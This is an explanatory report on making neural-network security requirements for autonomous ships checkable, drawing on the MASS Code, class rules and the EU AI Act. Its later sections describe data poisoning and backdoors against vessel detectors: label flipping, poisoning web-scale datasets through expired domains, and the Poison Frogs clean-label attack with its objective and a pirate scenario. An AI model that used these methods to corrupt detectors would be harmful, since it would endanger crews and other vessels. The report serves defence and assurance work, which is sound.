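# Trustworthy training data and fault-free neural networks in safety-critical control

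## What the two requirements ask of a ship's neural networks

An autonomous ship can, to a varying degree, operate without human intervention. Its neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, detect other vessels in camera images. In some experimental systems, they also steer the ship to its berth. These uses are safety-critical because a failure can directly cause death, serious damage or pollution.

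*Formulating Cybersecurity Requirements for Autonomous Ships Using the SQUARE Methodology* (Yoo and Jo, 2023) sets out eight security requirements, two of which concern the neural networks themselves. R-04 reads "Security design must be performed to eliminate defects in the neural network", and R-06 reads "AI must be trained using reliable training data". Tracing a single camera image through the ship helps show how much is needed to meet them.

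### From camera image to rudder

The International Maritime Organization's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The code defines control as acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a shipborne system they built that performs the first two of these steps. They recorded test data with it off Zhoushan in China. Its camera, mounted 12.5 metres up, produces images of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Every second, the system passes one image to a neural network that draws boxes around ships.

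A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its basic unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative values with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Thousands of these units form layers, and each layer's results are the next layer's inputs. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. The detector in NavEYE is small, with 2.6 million weights.

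Training sets the network's weights. Engineers start from random values or the weights of an earlier network, and feed in images on which people have drawn the correct boxes. The loss, L, measures how far the network's boxes are from the human ones. For each weight w, the training program works out which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the weight a small step that way, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is the step size. Liu and colleagues ran through their training images 300 times.

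Nobody in this procedure writes down what a ship looks like. The code contains multiplications and additions that are much the same for a network that finds ships and one that finds cats. Liu and colleagues tested a standard detector design, YOLO11n, with weights trained on a general photo collection, and it scored 58.37% on their ship images. The score is an average precision that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least half. After further training on ship images, the same design with the same number of weights scored 91.03%. A programmer who read the code could not have predicted either figure. Reading the weights would hardly help, since there are 2.6 million of them and no single one represents a hull or a buoy.

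A bounding box in a camera image does not give another vessel's name, speed or exact distance, so the ship needs its other sensors. AIS, the radio system by which ships report identity and position, supplies the name and speed, but it updates slowly and covers only ships that transmit. Radar also detects ships that do not transmit, but it can miss wooden boats and floating debris, and glare, reflections and spray degrade camera images, according to *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025). Commercial ships still rely mainly on radar, electronic charts and AIS to avoid collisions, according to the trade news site MarineLink in *SEA.AI, Anschütz to Integrate Machine Vision into Autonomics Navigation Suite* (2026). Suppliers are adding machine vision to detect what those systems miss.

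Combining data from the sensors is called fusion. NavEYE first merges the radar and AIS tracks of each ship, giving AIS more weight at longer range because radar position errors increase with distance. It then converts each camera box's position into a bearing. For an image W pixels wide with a horizontal field of view h, the equivalent focal length is f = W / (2 tan(h/2)), and a box Δu pixels from the centre line lies at an angle of arctan(Δu/f). For this camera, f is about 1,572 pixels, so a ship 400 pixels off centre is about 14 degrees off the bow. The box's vertical position gives a rough distance, since nearer ships appear lower in the image. Finally, the program compares every box with every track and chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch.

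The pairing was right in 83.07% of cases overall, against 32.25% with bearing alone. Accuracy was 96.54% in open water but fell to 74.89% in narrow channels, where ships line up behind one another, so about one pairing in four there was wrong or missing.

NavEYE gives its picture to a human navigator, who decides what to do. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that makes this decision using ordinary optimisation and no neural network. The planner first calculates two quantities that navigators have long used. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and u is one's own velocity relative to the other ship, the time to the closest point of approach is r·u/|u|², and the distance at that point is |r − u·(r·u/|u|²)|. When both fall below set thresholds, the planner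 rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision and requires the ship to pass on the side set by the international collision regulations (COLREGs). It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the intended one, or stops the ship if none remains. The ship's control system turns the chosen velocity into rudder and engine commands, the ship moves, and the next image shows a changed scene.

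Patil and colleagues tested this only in simulation. They allow for errors in the other ship's position and speed by enlarging the forbidden region, provided that the errors stay within a known bound. If the detector, radar and AIS all miss a boat, there is no estimated position for the bound to apply to, and even a correct planner can steer into the boat. Menges and Rasheed (2024), in *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels*, likewise note that limited awareness of the surroundings can produce faulty commands in a closed control loop. Some designs also use a network to steer. Yoo and Jo describe berthing systems in which a network learns from recordings of manual control and then acts as the main controller.

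The gap between open water and narrow channels shows why an accuracy figure means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for, such as area, weather and traffic, its operational design domain (ODD). For example, the bridge of one planned ore carrier would be unmanned only in defined low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage, as MarineLink reported in *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). A ship that can no longer stay within its approved operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state, which might mean stopping or holding position.

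### How Yoo and Jo arrived at R-04 and R-06

Yoo and Jo used SQUARE, a nine-step method for settling security requirements before developers build anything. *Security Quality Requirements Engineering (SQUARE) Methodology* (Mead, Hough and Stehney, 2005) laid it out for information technology projects.

| Step | What Mead and colleagues ask for | What Yoo and Jo did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on definitions | One glossary that all stakeholders accept | Took terms from the cyber-resilience rules of the classification societies, which certify ships |
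| 2. Identify security goals | One business goal and about six ranked security goals | Set five goals: integrity, reliability, stability, access control, availability |
| 3. Develop artifacts | Architecture diagrams, misuse cases, attack trees | Drew a network model and an attack tree, and wrote four attack scenarios |
| 4. Assess risks | A structured assessment with likelihoods | Scored twelve threats from 1 to 3, informally |
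| 5. Select an elicitation technique | One that suits the stakeholders and the project | Chose scenario-based analysis |
| 6. Elicit requirements | Verifiable requirements, with numbers where possible | Wrote R-01 to R-08 |
| 7. Categorise | Sort by level and by whether essential | Grouped the requirements under the five goals |
| 8. Prioritise | Stakeholders rank, using the risk results | Ranked them high, medium or low |
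| 9. Inspect | Search for ambiguity, inconsistency and mistaken assumptions | Matched each requirement to a control in the class rules |

The four scenarios cover attacks at successive points in the data's path. In a dataset attack, someone adds malicious samples to the training images (data poisoning), and the network learns to misjudge an island or a bridge. In a sensor attack, a sound network receives false position or AIS signals, and a berthing system might misjudge the distance to the quay and hit it. The neural network attack targets the program that turns inputs into outputs. The communication attack exploits shipboard data links that have neither encryption nor authentication, so an intruder can read and alter the traffic. Apart from R-04 and R-06, the resulting requirements are familiar from other industrial systems: sensors that verify identification data, protection against tampering,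 minimum functions during a denial-of-service attack, encryption, blocked connections, and defences against malware.

Yoo and Jo rank R-04 high and R-06 medium. The order appears to follow from their threat scores, which give a 3 to buffer overflow and brute forcing against the network, and a 2 to poisoning and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern in the input sets off). The scores reflect impact and how easily an attacker can gain access, but Yoo and Jo give no rule for combining these and no likelihoods, and they call their approach informal. They also report no sessions with shipowners, builders or crews, although Mead and colleagues make the whole method depend on their participation. The difference between high and medium is therefore the two authors' own judgement. A developer would be unwise to treat R-06 as the lesser task, given how much the training images changed the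 detector's score in NavEYE.

The ranking also lists R-02, on protecting sensor data in transmission, as both high and low. The low entry is probably a mistake, because the only threat rated low is eavesdropping, which encryption under R-05 would address. The ninth step is meant to catch such mistakes, but Yoo and Jo used it for the class rules instead.

A more serious weakness is that the attacks listed against the network itself (buffer overflow, brute forcing and malware) are ordinary attacks on software. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. Brute forcing means trying every possibility, such as every password. These attacks would work as well against a program with no neural network, and a ship protected against all of them could still fail to detect a fishing boat.

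Yoo and Jo cite a few published defences but do not say how a shipyard should meet R-04 or R-06. That omission alone is acceptable under SQUARE, where a requirement states what a system should do and the designers decide how. But Mead and colleagues also insist that someone must be able to check afterwards whether the requirement has been met. For example, they reject "improve the availability" of a service centre but accept "at least 300 simultaneous connections". R-04 and R-06 resemble the rejected example. R-04 prescribes an activity, security design, but includes no criterion an inspector could use to tell that the defects are gone.

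"Reliable" in R-06 has a similar problem. It can mean data integrity, which is the absence of unauthorised or accidental changes to what the source recorded. Data with integrity can still be false, as when a receiver faithfully stores a false position broadcast by a ship, or when an annotator labels a buoy as a boat. Data can also be intact and true but unsuitable for training, for example if every picture shows calm seas at noon. Protecting the files against tampering therefore addresses only part of R-06.

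### Three readings of "defect-free"

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) cautions that standards use the words fault, error and failure inconsistently. In the MASS Code, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail, and a failure is the loss of the ability to do the specified job. A defect is a fault built into the network or its software, and it may never lead to a failure if the situation that exposes it never arises. R-04 requires a network without defects, which can mean at least three things.

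They may mean that the software has no programming errors, such as buffer overflows or code that passes the red and blue values of each pixel in the wrong order. Swapping the colors wouldn't crash the program, but it would make the detector perform worse. The evidence comes from code reviews, automatic code analysis, and tests that run the same images through the development and shipboard versions and compare the results. Much of this evidence stays valid when engineers retrain the network, as long as they don't change the code.

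A fault-free network may mean one that has learned no wrong behaviour. Code review cannot establish this, because every line of code can be correct while the detector mistakes a wave for a hull or overlooks a kind of boat that was missing from the training images. Developers have to define correct behaviour within the ODD, then test the network on images it did not learn from or, for some narrow properties, prove mathematically that they hold. Eliminating all wrong behaviour is out of reach. The best detector in NavEYE scored 94.01%, on images from one voyage along one stretch of coast. A usable requirement would have to specify which mistakes matter, how often they may occur and in what conditions. Retraining changes the weights, so the tests and proofs must be repeated for each new version. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, because it has no effect until its trigger appears.

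They may instead mean that the hardware has not corrupted the weights or the computation. Such corruption is strictly a fault and not a defect, since nobody built it in, but the corrupted network is no longer the one that the developers tested. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in memory. *PHOENIX* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: no effect, a crash, or silent data corruption, in which the program continues with wrong values unnoticed by the user. The size of the error depends heavily on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the top bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) separates such random faults from bit flips that an attacker chooses, and cites work in which early layers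 were more fragile than later ones. The evidence has to come from the equipment on board, through checks that stored weights still match the approved copy and trials in which engineers inject faults and watch what the network does.

None of these kinds of evidence can replace another. A matching checksum shows that the ship carries the approved weights, but not that those weights are free of backdoors. A high test score ashore does not rule out a memory chip failure in the second year of service.

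For all three, the MASS Code also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification shows that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development, and validation shows that it is effective and safe in real operation. If the specification requires a detection score of 90% on an agreed set of images, a test on those images can verify that the system meets it. A score on stored images cannot show whether 90% is enough for a ship with nobody on the bridge, which is a matter for validation.

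## Turning the requirements into claims that can be checked

The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) requires an autonomous navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness". It does not put a number on "adequate", so a developer cannot use it to look up whether a detection score of 90% is enough. The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. Its general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The developer has to propose criteria that meet this benchmark, and the flag state's maritime authority has to agree to them.

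### What the MASS Code requires

The code is voluntary for now, and its provisions use "should" throughout. The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) aims to adopt a binding version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to the committee's report. In the meantime, governments and industry are to report how the voluntary code works in practice. The committee had no time in May to design this "experience-building phase" and will return to it at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026. The binding text is due to be developed in 2028, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

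The provisions that bear most directly on R-04 and R-06 are in chapter 9, on system design, and chapter 10, on software.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open for a vessel detector |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 Redundancy and fault tolerance | Redundant subsystems that maintain functions when components fail; recovery at reduced performance | Whether a second copy of the same network counts as redundant |
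| 9.8 Security and cybersecurity | Measures against security and cyber risks, including unauthorised access | Whether the training servers ashore are part of the system |
| 9.9 Data management and quality | Data management systems that ensure accuracy, integrity and quality | Which data, how accurate, and who checks |
| 9.12 Testing and validation | Simulation, then component, integration and system tests; remote operators take part in validation | Which images, how many, and what score passes |
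| 10.1 Proportionality | An explicit, well-defined ODD for the software | How finely to describe light, weather and traffic |
| 10.4 Transparency and explainability | Auditable methods, data sources and design documents | What would count as explaining the output of 2.6 million weights |
| 10.6 Robustness | Consistent performance in a variety of circumstances, tested over the whole life cycle | Which disturbances, and how strong |
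| 10.8 Unintended bias | Design that prevents unintended bias | Whether this includes bias against rarely photographed kinds of boat |

Provision 9.9 comes closest to R-06. Its single sentence names accuracy and quality as well as integrity, so it covers more than protection against tampering. But it does not mention training data, and because it is in a chapter about the ship's systems, a reader could reasonably take it to cover only the data on board. The reference to auditable data sources in 10.4 gives a developer a better argument for including the training set.

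The code's 24 chapters mention neither machine learning nor artificial intelligence. This is partly deliberate, because one of the code's principles is to be technology neutral, and a rule that named today's networks might become outdated. As a result, the code gives inspectors no guidance on how learned software differs from written software. For software quality, it refers to general standards such as IEC 61508 (functional safety of electronic systems) and UR E22 (ships' computer-based systems), which suit the part of a detector that programmers wrote.

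The difference matters for redundancy. If two detectors each miss 5% of boats and their misses are independent, both miss the same boat only 0.25% of the time. Two copies of one network that receive the same image miss exactly the same boats, so the joint rate stays at 5%. For cases in between, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 2.6%, ten times the independent figure. A spare computer with the same weights protects against a dead memory chip, but the ship needs something that fails differently, such as radar, to protect against a learned mistake. The code gives some support for requiring this, since 9.6 includes systematic failures and chapter 7 requires the risk assessment to consider events that affect several systems at once.

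### The class rules behind Yoo and Jo's mapping

Classification societies have developed binding rules on cyber security through their international association, IACS. UR E26 covers the whole ship, and UR E27 covers individual systems and equipment. Both apply to new ships contracted for construction on or after 1 July 2024. The MASS Code's chapter on connectivity refers to both, and to UR E22.

UR E26 follows the usual security management cycle of identifying assets, protecting them, detecting incidents, responding and recovering. The builder and owner must keep an inventory of computer systems, divide the network into zones, control remote access, monitor the network, and prepare for local manual operation and recovery from backups. UR E27 lists 30 security capabilities for every system in scope, such as user authentication, malware protection and audit logs, and another 11 for systems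 that connect to untrusted networks. UR E27 also requires suppliers to follow a secure development process, including rules on signing keys, security updates and hardening instructions.

In the ninth step of their analysis, Yoo and Jo matched R-04 to a control called "security functionality verification" and R-06 to one called "input validation". The contents of these controls do not fit the requirements, although their names sound right.

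Security functionality verification means that technicians can check whether a system's security functions work as intended, and that the system reports anomalies it finds during maintenance. For example, a technician might confirm that a vessel detector locks out unknown users and that its malware scanner is running, but a detector that never learned to recognise fishing boats would still pass these checks.

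Input validation requires a system to check the syntax, length and content of any data that reaches it over an untrusted network and influences its actions. This helps prevent buffer overflows by rejecting messages that are too long before they reach memory. But the check runs on the ship, while training takes place ashore, usually months earlier. Even if the developer ran the same kind of check on the training set, it would not detect that an attacker had relabelled 500 pictures of fishing boats as buoys, because every file would still be a valid image of the right size with a permitted label.

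Such a check is still worth running ashore, since it catches damaged files and boxes that lie outside the picture. The class rules also help protect the finished weights on board through access control and protection against malicious code. Neither of the two controls that Yoo and Jo chose covers the truth of the training data or the behaviour the network learned from it.

### Guidance written for machine learning

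The classification society Bureau Veritas addresses this subject in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025). The document covers a system from the description of its use through risk assessment, data collection, model development and installation to monitoring and maintenance. It gives recommendations on data quality, test metrics and monitoring in service, and distinguishes the provider, who develops the system, from the deployer, who adapts, operates and supervises it. NI692 is a guidance note, so it has less force than the society's rules.

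One exclusion that matters for ships is cybersecurity, which the note leaves entirely to a separate set of rules, NR659. Data poisoning falls between the two documents because it is an attack that produces bad data. A developer could check the data only for honest mistakes and leave attacks to a security team that examines only the ship's network. Someone has to be explicitly assigned responsibility for data poisoning.

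The note also doesn't cover how machine learning components are integrated into larger systems. In NavEYE, the pairing of camera boxes with radar and AIS tracks often failed in narrow channels, so the navigator can see the wrong name beside a ship even when the detector finds every ship in the image. Assessing the detector alone would not reveal this error.

Developers who use the note alongside the MASS Code also need to distinguish two meanings of "validation". Under the code, validation concerns real operation. In the note, as in most writing on machine learning, it is a step in which engineers compare configurations of a model and pick the best. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a network "validated" in the note's sense before it has been used at sea.

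"Fallback state" causes a similar problem. The code defines it as a state of the whole ship. If a single system leaves its own ODD but the ship as a whole stays within limits, the ship is only in a "degraded state". However, provision 9.6 uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, and Bureau Veritas uses it for the machine learning system itself. In a claim, it is safer to describe the event, for example "the ship slows to 3 knots and alerts the remote operator".

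### The EU's case for AI standards at sea

The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft proposal on behalf of the EU's 27 member states, argues that the MASS Code would not provide sufficient procedures for assessing the reliability, robustness, transparency, cybersecurity or human oversight of AI in navigation and communication equipment. The Commission drafted the submission before the Code was finished, but the adopted text supports its argument, because Chapter 10 sets out principles for most of these subjects without giving a procedure for assessing any of them.

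According to the draft, without a standard the bodies that certify equipment have no objective benchmark, so they must either turn applicants away or approve products on criteria that differ from one body to the next. The Commission proposed a standard on risk management, data quality and governance, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight, and documentation. It would apply only where a malfunction of the AI could endanger people, property or the environment, and only to equipment that SOLAS requires, such as radar, electronic charts and AIS. It might therefore not cover a camera detector that an owner installs voluntarily, unless the detector feeds one of the required systems.

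The draft asked the committee to approve the work at once and finish it in 2028. The paper that the committee considered in May, under "any other business", had a more cautious title, which referred only to "considerations on the need" for such standards. According to *Full IMO Paper*, a notice from the International Maritime Rescue Federation, the May paper calls for robust, formal standards to ensure safety, reliability and human control.

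The committee did not start the work. Some speakers thought the subject was important but that a formal proposal for the next meeting was premature. Others wanted a broader scope that included AI used by companies ashore. According to the International Maritime Organization, the committee noted the paper and invited interested states to join its sponsors in proposing a non-mandatory instrument on AI in safety-critical equipment at a future session. A voluntary cyber code for shipping is further along, with a target of 2028.

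The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for high-risk systems that correspond closely to R-04 and R-06. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, and obliges developers to address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. These articles do not directly bind manufacturers of equipment covered by the EU's Marine Equipment Directive, but Article 105 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for that equipment.

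The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the date its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products would apply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whichever date applies, the maker of a ship's detector will have to pass a data-quality test only when the Commission writes one into the marine equipment rules. Those rules mostly adopt IMO's standards, so the delay at IMO also slows the EU.

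### What aviation and road transport can lend

Aviation regulators have worked out in more detail what a developer of a learned component should show. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for a process that adds data management, training and checks of the trained model to the usual steps of aircraft software development. In 2024 it published guidance for systems that assist or team up with a human, and in November 2025 it began consulting on proposed specifications. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing a matching process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It focuses on networks that finish learning before they enter service. These are also the easier case for a ship, because their approved weights stay fixed.

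In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends two older road-vehicle standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers electronic malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's, treat the dataset as a product with its own specification and tests, and assemble the results into a safety argument.

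These documents describe a method that a shipyard can adopt without waiting for IMO, though none of them contains a figure for spotting a wooden boat against the sun. The shipyard starts with a requirement for the whole craft, derives a requirement for the network from it, and then derives one for the data.

### Finding what could go wrong

A claim is only as good as the list of threats it is based on. Yoo and Jo built their list from an attack tree, which starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into the ways of achieving it. For a detector, the goal might be "the ship does not notice a small boat". The attacker could achieve this in several ways, such as training a backdoor into the network, replacing the weights on board, or dazzling the camera. Each of these divides into steps, some of which must succeed together. For a backdoor, the attacker must get pictures into the training set,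 get them past any screening, and later show the trigger to the ship's camera.

The analyst can use this structure to calculate the attacker's lowest cost, by adding up the costs of steps that are all necessary and taking the cheapest where one of several is enough. Suppose that the backdoor's three steps cost €2,000, €5,000 and €1,000, and that replacing the weights requires €20,000 to reach the ship's computer and €50,000 to get around the signature check. The backdoor then costs €8,000 in total, and replacing the weights costs €70,000. Better signatures would not raise the attacker's lowest cost. Screening that raised the cost of the backdoor's second step to €40,000 would raise the lowest cost to €43,000, provided that dazzling the camera costs more than that. The amounts in this example are invented, and in practice the analyst has to guess them. The ranking of the attacks can still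 be informative if it stays the same when the guesses change a lot.

An attack tree begins with an attacker, so it omits accidental failures, such as a network overlooking fishing boats because its training data has too few photographs of them. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) covers these failures. Engineers go through the system part by part, write down how each part can fail, and trace the effect on the ship. They then commonly score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. Salt on the lens might score 8 × 6 × 3 = 144, and a flipped bit in the weights 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The totals are equal even though salt calls for a lens washer and a flipped bit for a checksum. Since the scores are ranks and not measurements, the product is useful for little more than rough sorting.

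MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. They include poisoning training data, tampering with models in the supply chain, and crafting inputs that a model misreads. An analyst can take each failure mode in the FMECA and search ATLAS for a technique that would cause it deliberately. For example, the failure mode "misses boats with orange hulls" could arise by accident from a shortage of orange boats in the training images, which a count would reveal. It could also result from poisoning, in which case the count may look normal, so the developer has to check where the images came from and who labelled them.

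The frequency score for the deliberate cause also needs a different basis. An attacker who finds one path closed will try another, whereas salt on the lens does not become more frequent because the shipyard has fixed the memory. The analyst should therefore base the score on ease of access and rescore the remaining paths after each new defence. ATLAS does not include techniques that nobody has reported yet, and its cases come mostly from ordinary computing, so people who know radar and seamanship have to add their own.

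Some accidents happen without an attacker or a broken part. STPA, one of the risk assessment methods listed in the MASS Code, looks for situations in which a command in a system is missing, wrong, badly timed, or stops too soon. For the command "give way to the boat on the starboard side", it would identify the case in which the detector finds the boat correctly but the planner receives the result twenty seconds late.

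### Claims for a vessel detector

One example is a coastal cargo ship that relies on a camera to find small boats ahead. Its ODD is a route between two named ports, in daylight, with visibility of at least 2 nautical miles, waves up to 1.25 metres, and a ship speed of at most 8 knots. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any rule.

The required detection range depends on how long the manoeuvre takes. Suppose the ship needs three minutes to decide, turn and get clear. The ship and a boat approaching at 4 knots close at a combined 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, so the gap between them shrinks by about 1,100 metres in that time. The detector must therefore find the boat when it is at least 1,100 metres away.

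An object of width w at distance d covers about f·w/d pixels, where f is the equivalent focal length. In an image from NavEYE's camera (f ≈ 1,572 pixels), a boat 3 metres wide, seen from the bow at about 1,100 metres, would be about 4 pixels wide. If the network needs 16 pixels, it will first recognise the boat at about 295 metres. Even if the ship stopped, the boat would cover 370 metres in three minutes, so slowing down cannot close the gap. The builder needs a longer lens, with f near 5,900 pixels. Its field of view would be only about 18 degrees, so four cameras would have to replace one that covers 63 degrees. More training images would not have solved this problem, and an average score over all ships would probably have hidden it.

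The claim should also count encounters instead of images. At one image per second, the camera takes 60 pictures of a boat in a minute. The network's misses in these pictures are not independent, since a white boat in the sun's glare may stay invisible for the whole minute. A network with an excellent score per image can therefore fail to detect one boat in fifty until it is too late. If the misses were independent, even a network that missed the boat in 10% of pictures would practically never miss it in all 60.

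The table below replaces "reliable training data" and "no defects" with claims of this kind. "Whole ODD" means all the conditions listed above.

| Claim | ODD | Threat or fault | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R-06: reliable data** | | | | | |
| The training files are the approved ones | Any conditions | Tampering or accidental change in storage | Signed list of file checksums | No mismatch | Log of the check before each training run |
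| The labels are correct | Whole ODD | Careless or malicious labelling | Second annotator checks a random sample | At most 1% of boats unlabelled or mislabelled | Audit of the sample, with margin of error |
| The images cover the conditions of use | Each combination of light, waves and boat type | Gaps in the recordings | Count separate boats in each combination | At least 200 boats in each | Coverage table and list of recording trips |
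| No unknown party supplied images | Any conditions | Data poisoning | Record of origin, and a limit per outside source | Every image traceable; no source above 5% | Supplier records and spot checks |
| **R-04: no defects** | | | | | |
| The shipboard program computes what the tested one did | Whole ODD | Programming or conversion error | Run the same images through both | Same boats found, boxes within 1 pixel, on 10,000 images | Comparison report for the installed version |
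| The detector finds small boats in time | Boats ahead, whole ODD | Wrong learned behaviour | Test on encounters kept out of training | 99% found by 1,100 m, with 95% confidence | Recorded encounters and sea trials |
| Known triggers do not hide boats | Whole ODD | Backdoor | Insert an agreed set of triggers into test images | Detection falls by at most 1 percentage point | Report by a separate test team |
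| Slight image changes do not hide boats | Agreed set of images | Adversarial example or sensor noise | Mathematical proof, or attack tests where proof fails | Holds for changes of up to 2 in 255 brightness levels on 95% of images | Proof output and list of failed images |
| The system notices altered weights | In service, any conditions | Memory fault or replaced file | Repeated checksum on board | Alarm within 10 seconds | Fault injection on the shipboard computer |
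| The system notices when it leaves its ODD | Visibility falling below 2 nautical miles | Fog, spray or a blocked lens | Runtime monitor | Alert within 5 seconds | Simulator and sea trials |

An inspector can check each of these claims and could find it false, which the original wording did not allow. The coverage row counts separate boats, so a developer cannot fill a gap with 200 pictures of the same trawler.

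The 99% in the detection row depends on the ship's other sensors. If radar misses 20% of wooden boats, and its misses are independent of the camera's, the two together miss 0.2%. That independence is doubtful, because a small, low boat in a choppy sea is hard for both to detect. The authority that approves the ship would have to compare the combined figure with how often a human lookout misses such boats, since the lookout is the relevant standard on a conventional ship. Without data on lookouts, the number the authority settles on will be partly a judgement.

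The backdoor row covers only known triggers. Nobody can test every pattern that might appear in front of a camera, so no test threshold could establish that the network has no backdoor at all. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by tracing where the images came from and searching the trained network for hidden behaviour, and should record what is left as an open risk for the authority to accept or refuse.

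## Protecting training data against errors and poisoning

Checksums can verify only one of the four claims about reliable training data, the one about storage. For the other three, people have to compare labels with images, collect the missing data, and track who supplied what. A check that is good at finding honest mistakes can be nearly useless against deliberate attacks, and vice versa.

### Errors that nobody intended

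*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examines ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. A program flagged items whose label disagreed with a trained model's confident prediction, and paid reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, rising to at least 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a standard photo collection. These are lower bounds because the program will have missed some errors.

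Those datasets mostly need one label per item. Someone labeling ship images has to find every boat and draw a box around it, which leaves more room for mistakes. Missing a boat is usually worse than giving it the wrong label, because training treats everything outside the boxes as background, so the network learns to ignore that boat.

Gaps in the training data are harder to see than wrong labels. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection*, trained a ship detector on images with about 178,000 labelled objects. About 71% were in the class "vessel/ship", 3,798 were kayaks and 1,926 were sailboats. The detector found only 46.7% of the kayaks in the test images but all of the sailboats, although the data contained about half as many sailboats as kayaks. When images are cut from video, a perfect score may mean only that the same sailboat was also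 in the training images.

Shuffling video frames before splitting them into training and test sets causes data leakage. Suppose a developer shuffles a video with 25 frames per second and sets aside 20% of the frames for testing. For about 96% of test frames (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), the network has trained on a picture taken 0.04 seconds earlier or later, with the same boat in the same light. The network can then score well by memorising, and its score will fall when the ship meets a boat that was not in the training data. Bureau Veritas advises that the training set should not share instances with the other datasets. A shuffled video complies with that wording because no frame appears twice, so the developer has to keep all frames from a voyage in the same dataset.

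### How attackers poison a training set

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, from targeted poisoning, which changes the result for chosen inputs. Backdoors are a form of targeted poisoning.

The simplest poisoning method is to flip labels and leave the images unchanged. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), deep networks can fit completely random labels with no training errors and then fail on new data. A low final training loss therefore doesn't show that the labels are right. Random flips lower the score on a correctly labelled test set, but an attacker who relabels only fishing boats with orange hulls hardly changes the average. The attacker may not need any knowledge of machine learning to access the files. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives an example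 in which the attacker breaks in by conventional means and adds junk data to the class they want the model to stop detecting.

If the developer uses public data, the attacker may not have to break in. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and users download the pictures for themselves. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, found that some of the addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy and fill with other pictures. For $60, they could have replaced 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of a collection of 400 million.

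#### Pictures with correct labels

Lee and Lee tested a method that survives any check of the labels. In their scenario, pirates want a ship's detector to take their boat for a ferry. They film the approach in advance and produce doctored ferry pictures with Poison Frogs, an algorithm that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018. For a genuine ferry picture b and a picture t of the pirates' boat, it searches for a picture p that minimises

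‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here φ(p) is the list of numbers that a network computes from p just before its final decision, and β sets the balance between the two terms. When both terms are small, φ(p) is close to the values for the pirates' boat, but p still looks like a ferry to a person. An annotator correctly labels p "ferry", and the network learns to classify pictures with these internal values as ferries. When the real boat approaches in a similar place, its picture produces nearly the same values. The attacker needs a network whose φ resembles the victim's, which is plausible when developers start from the same public weights.

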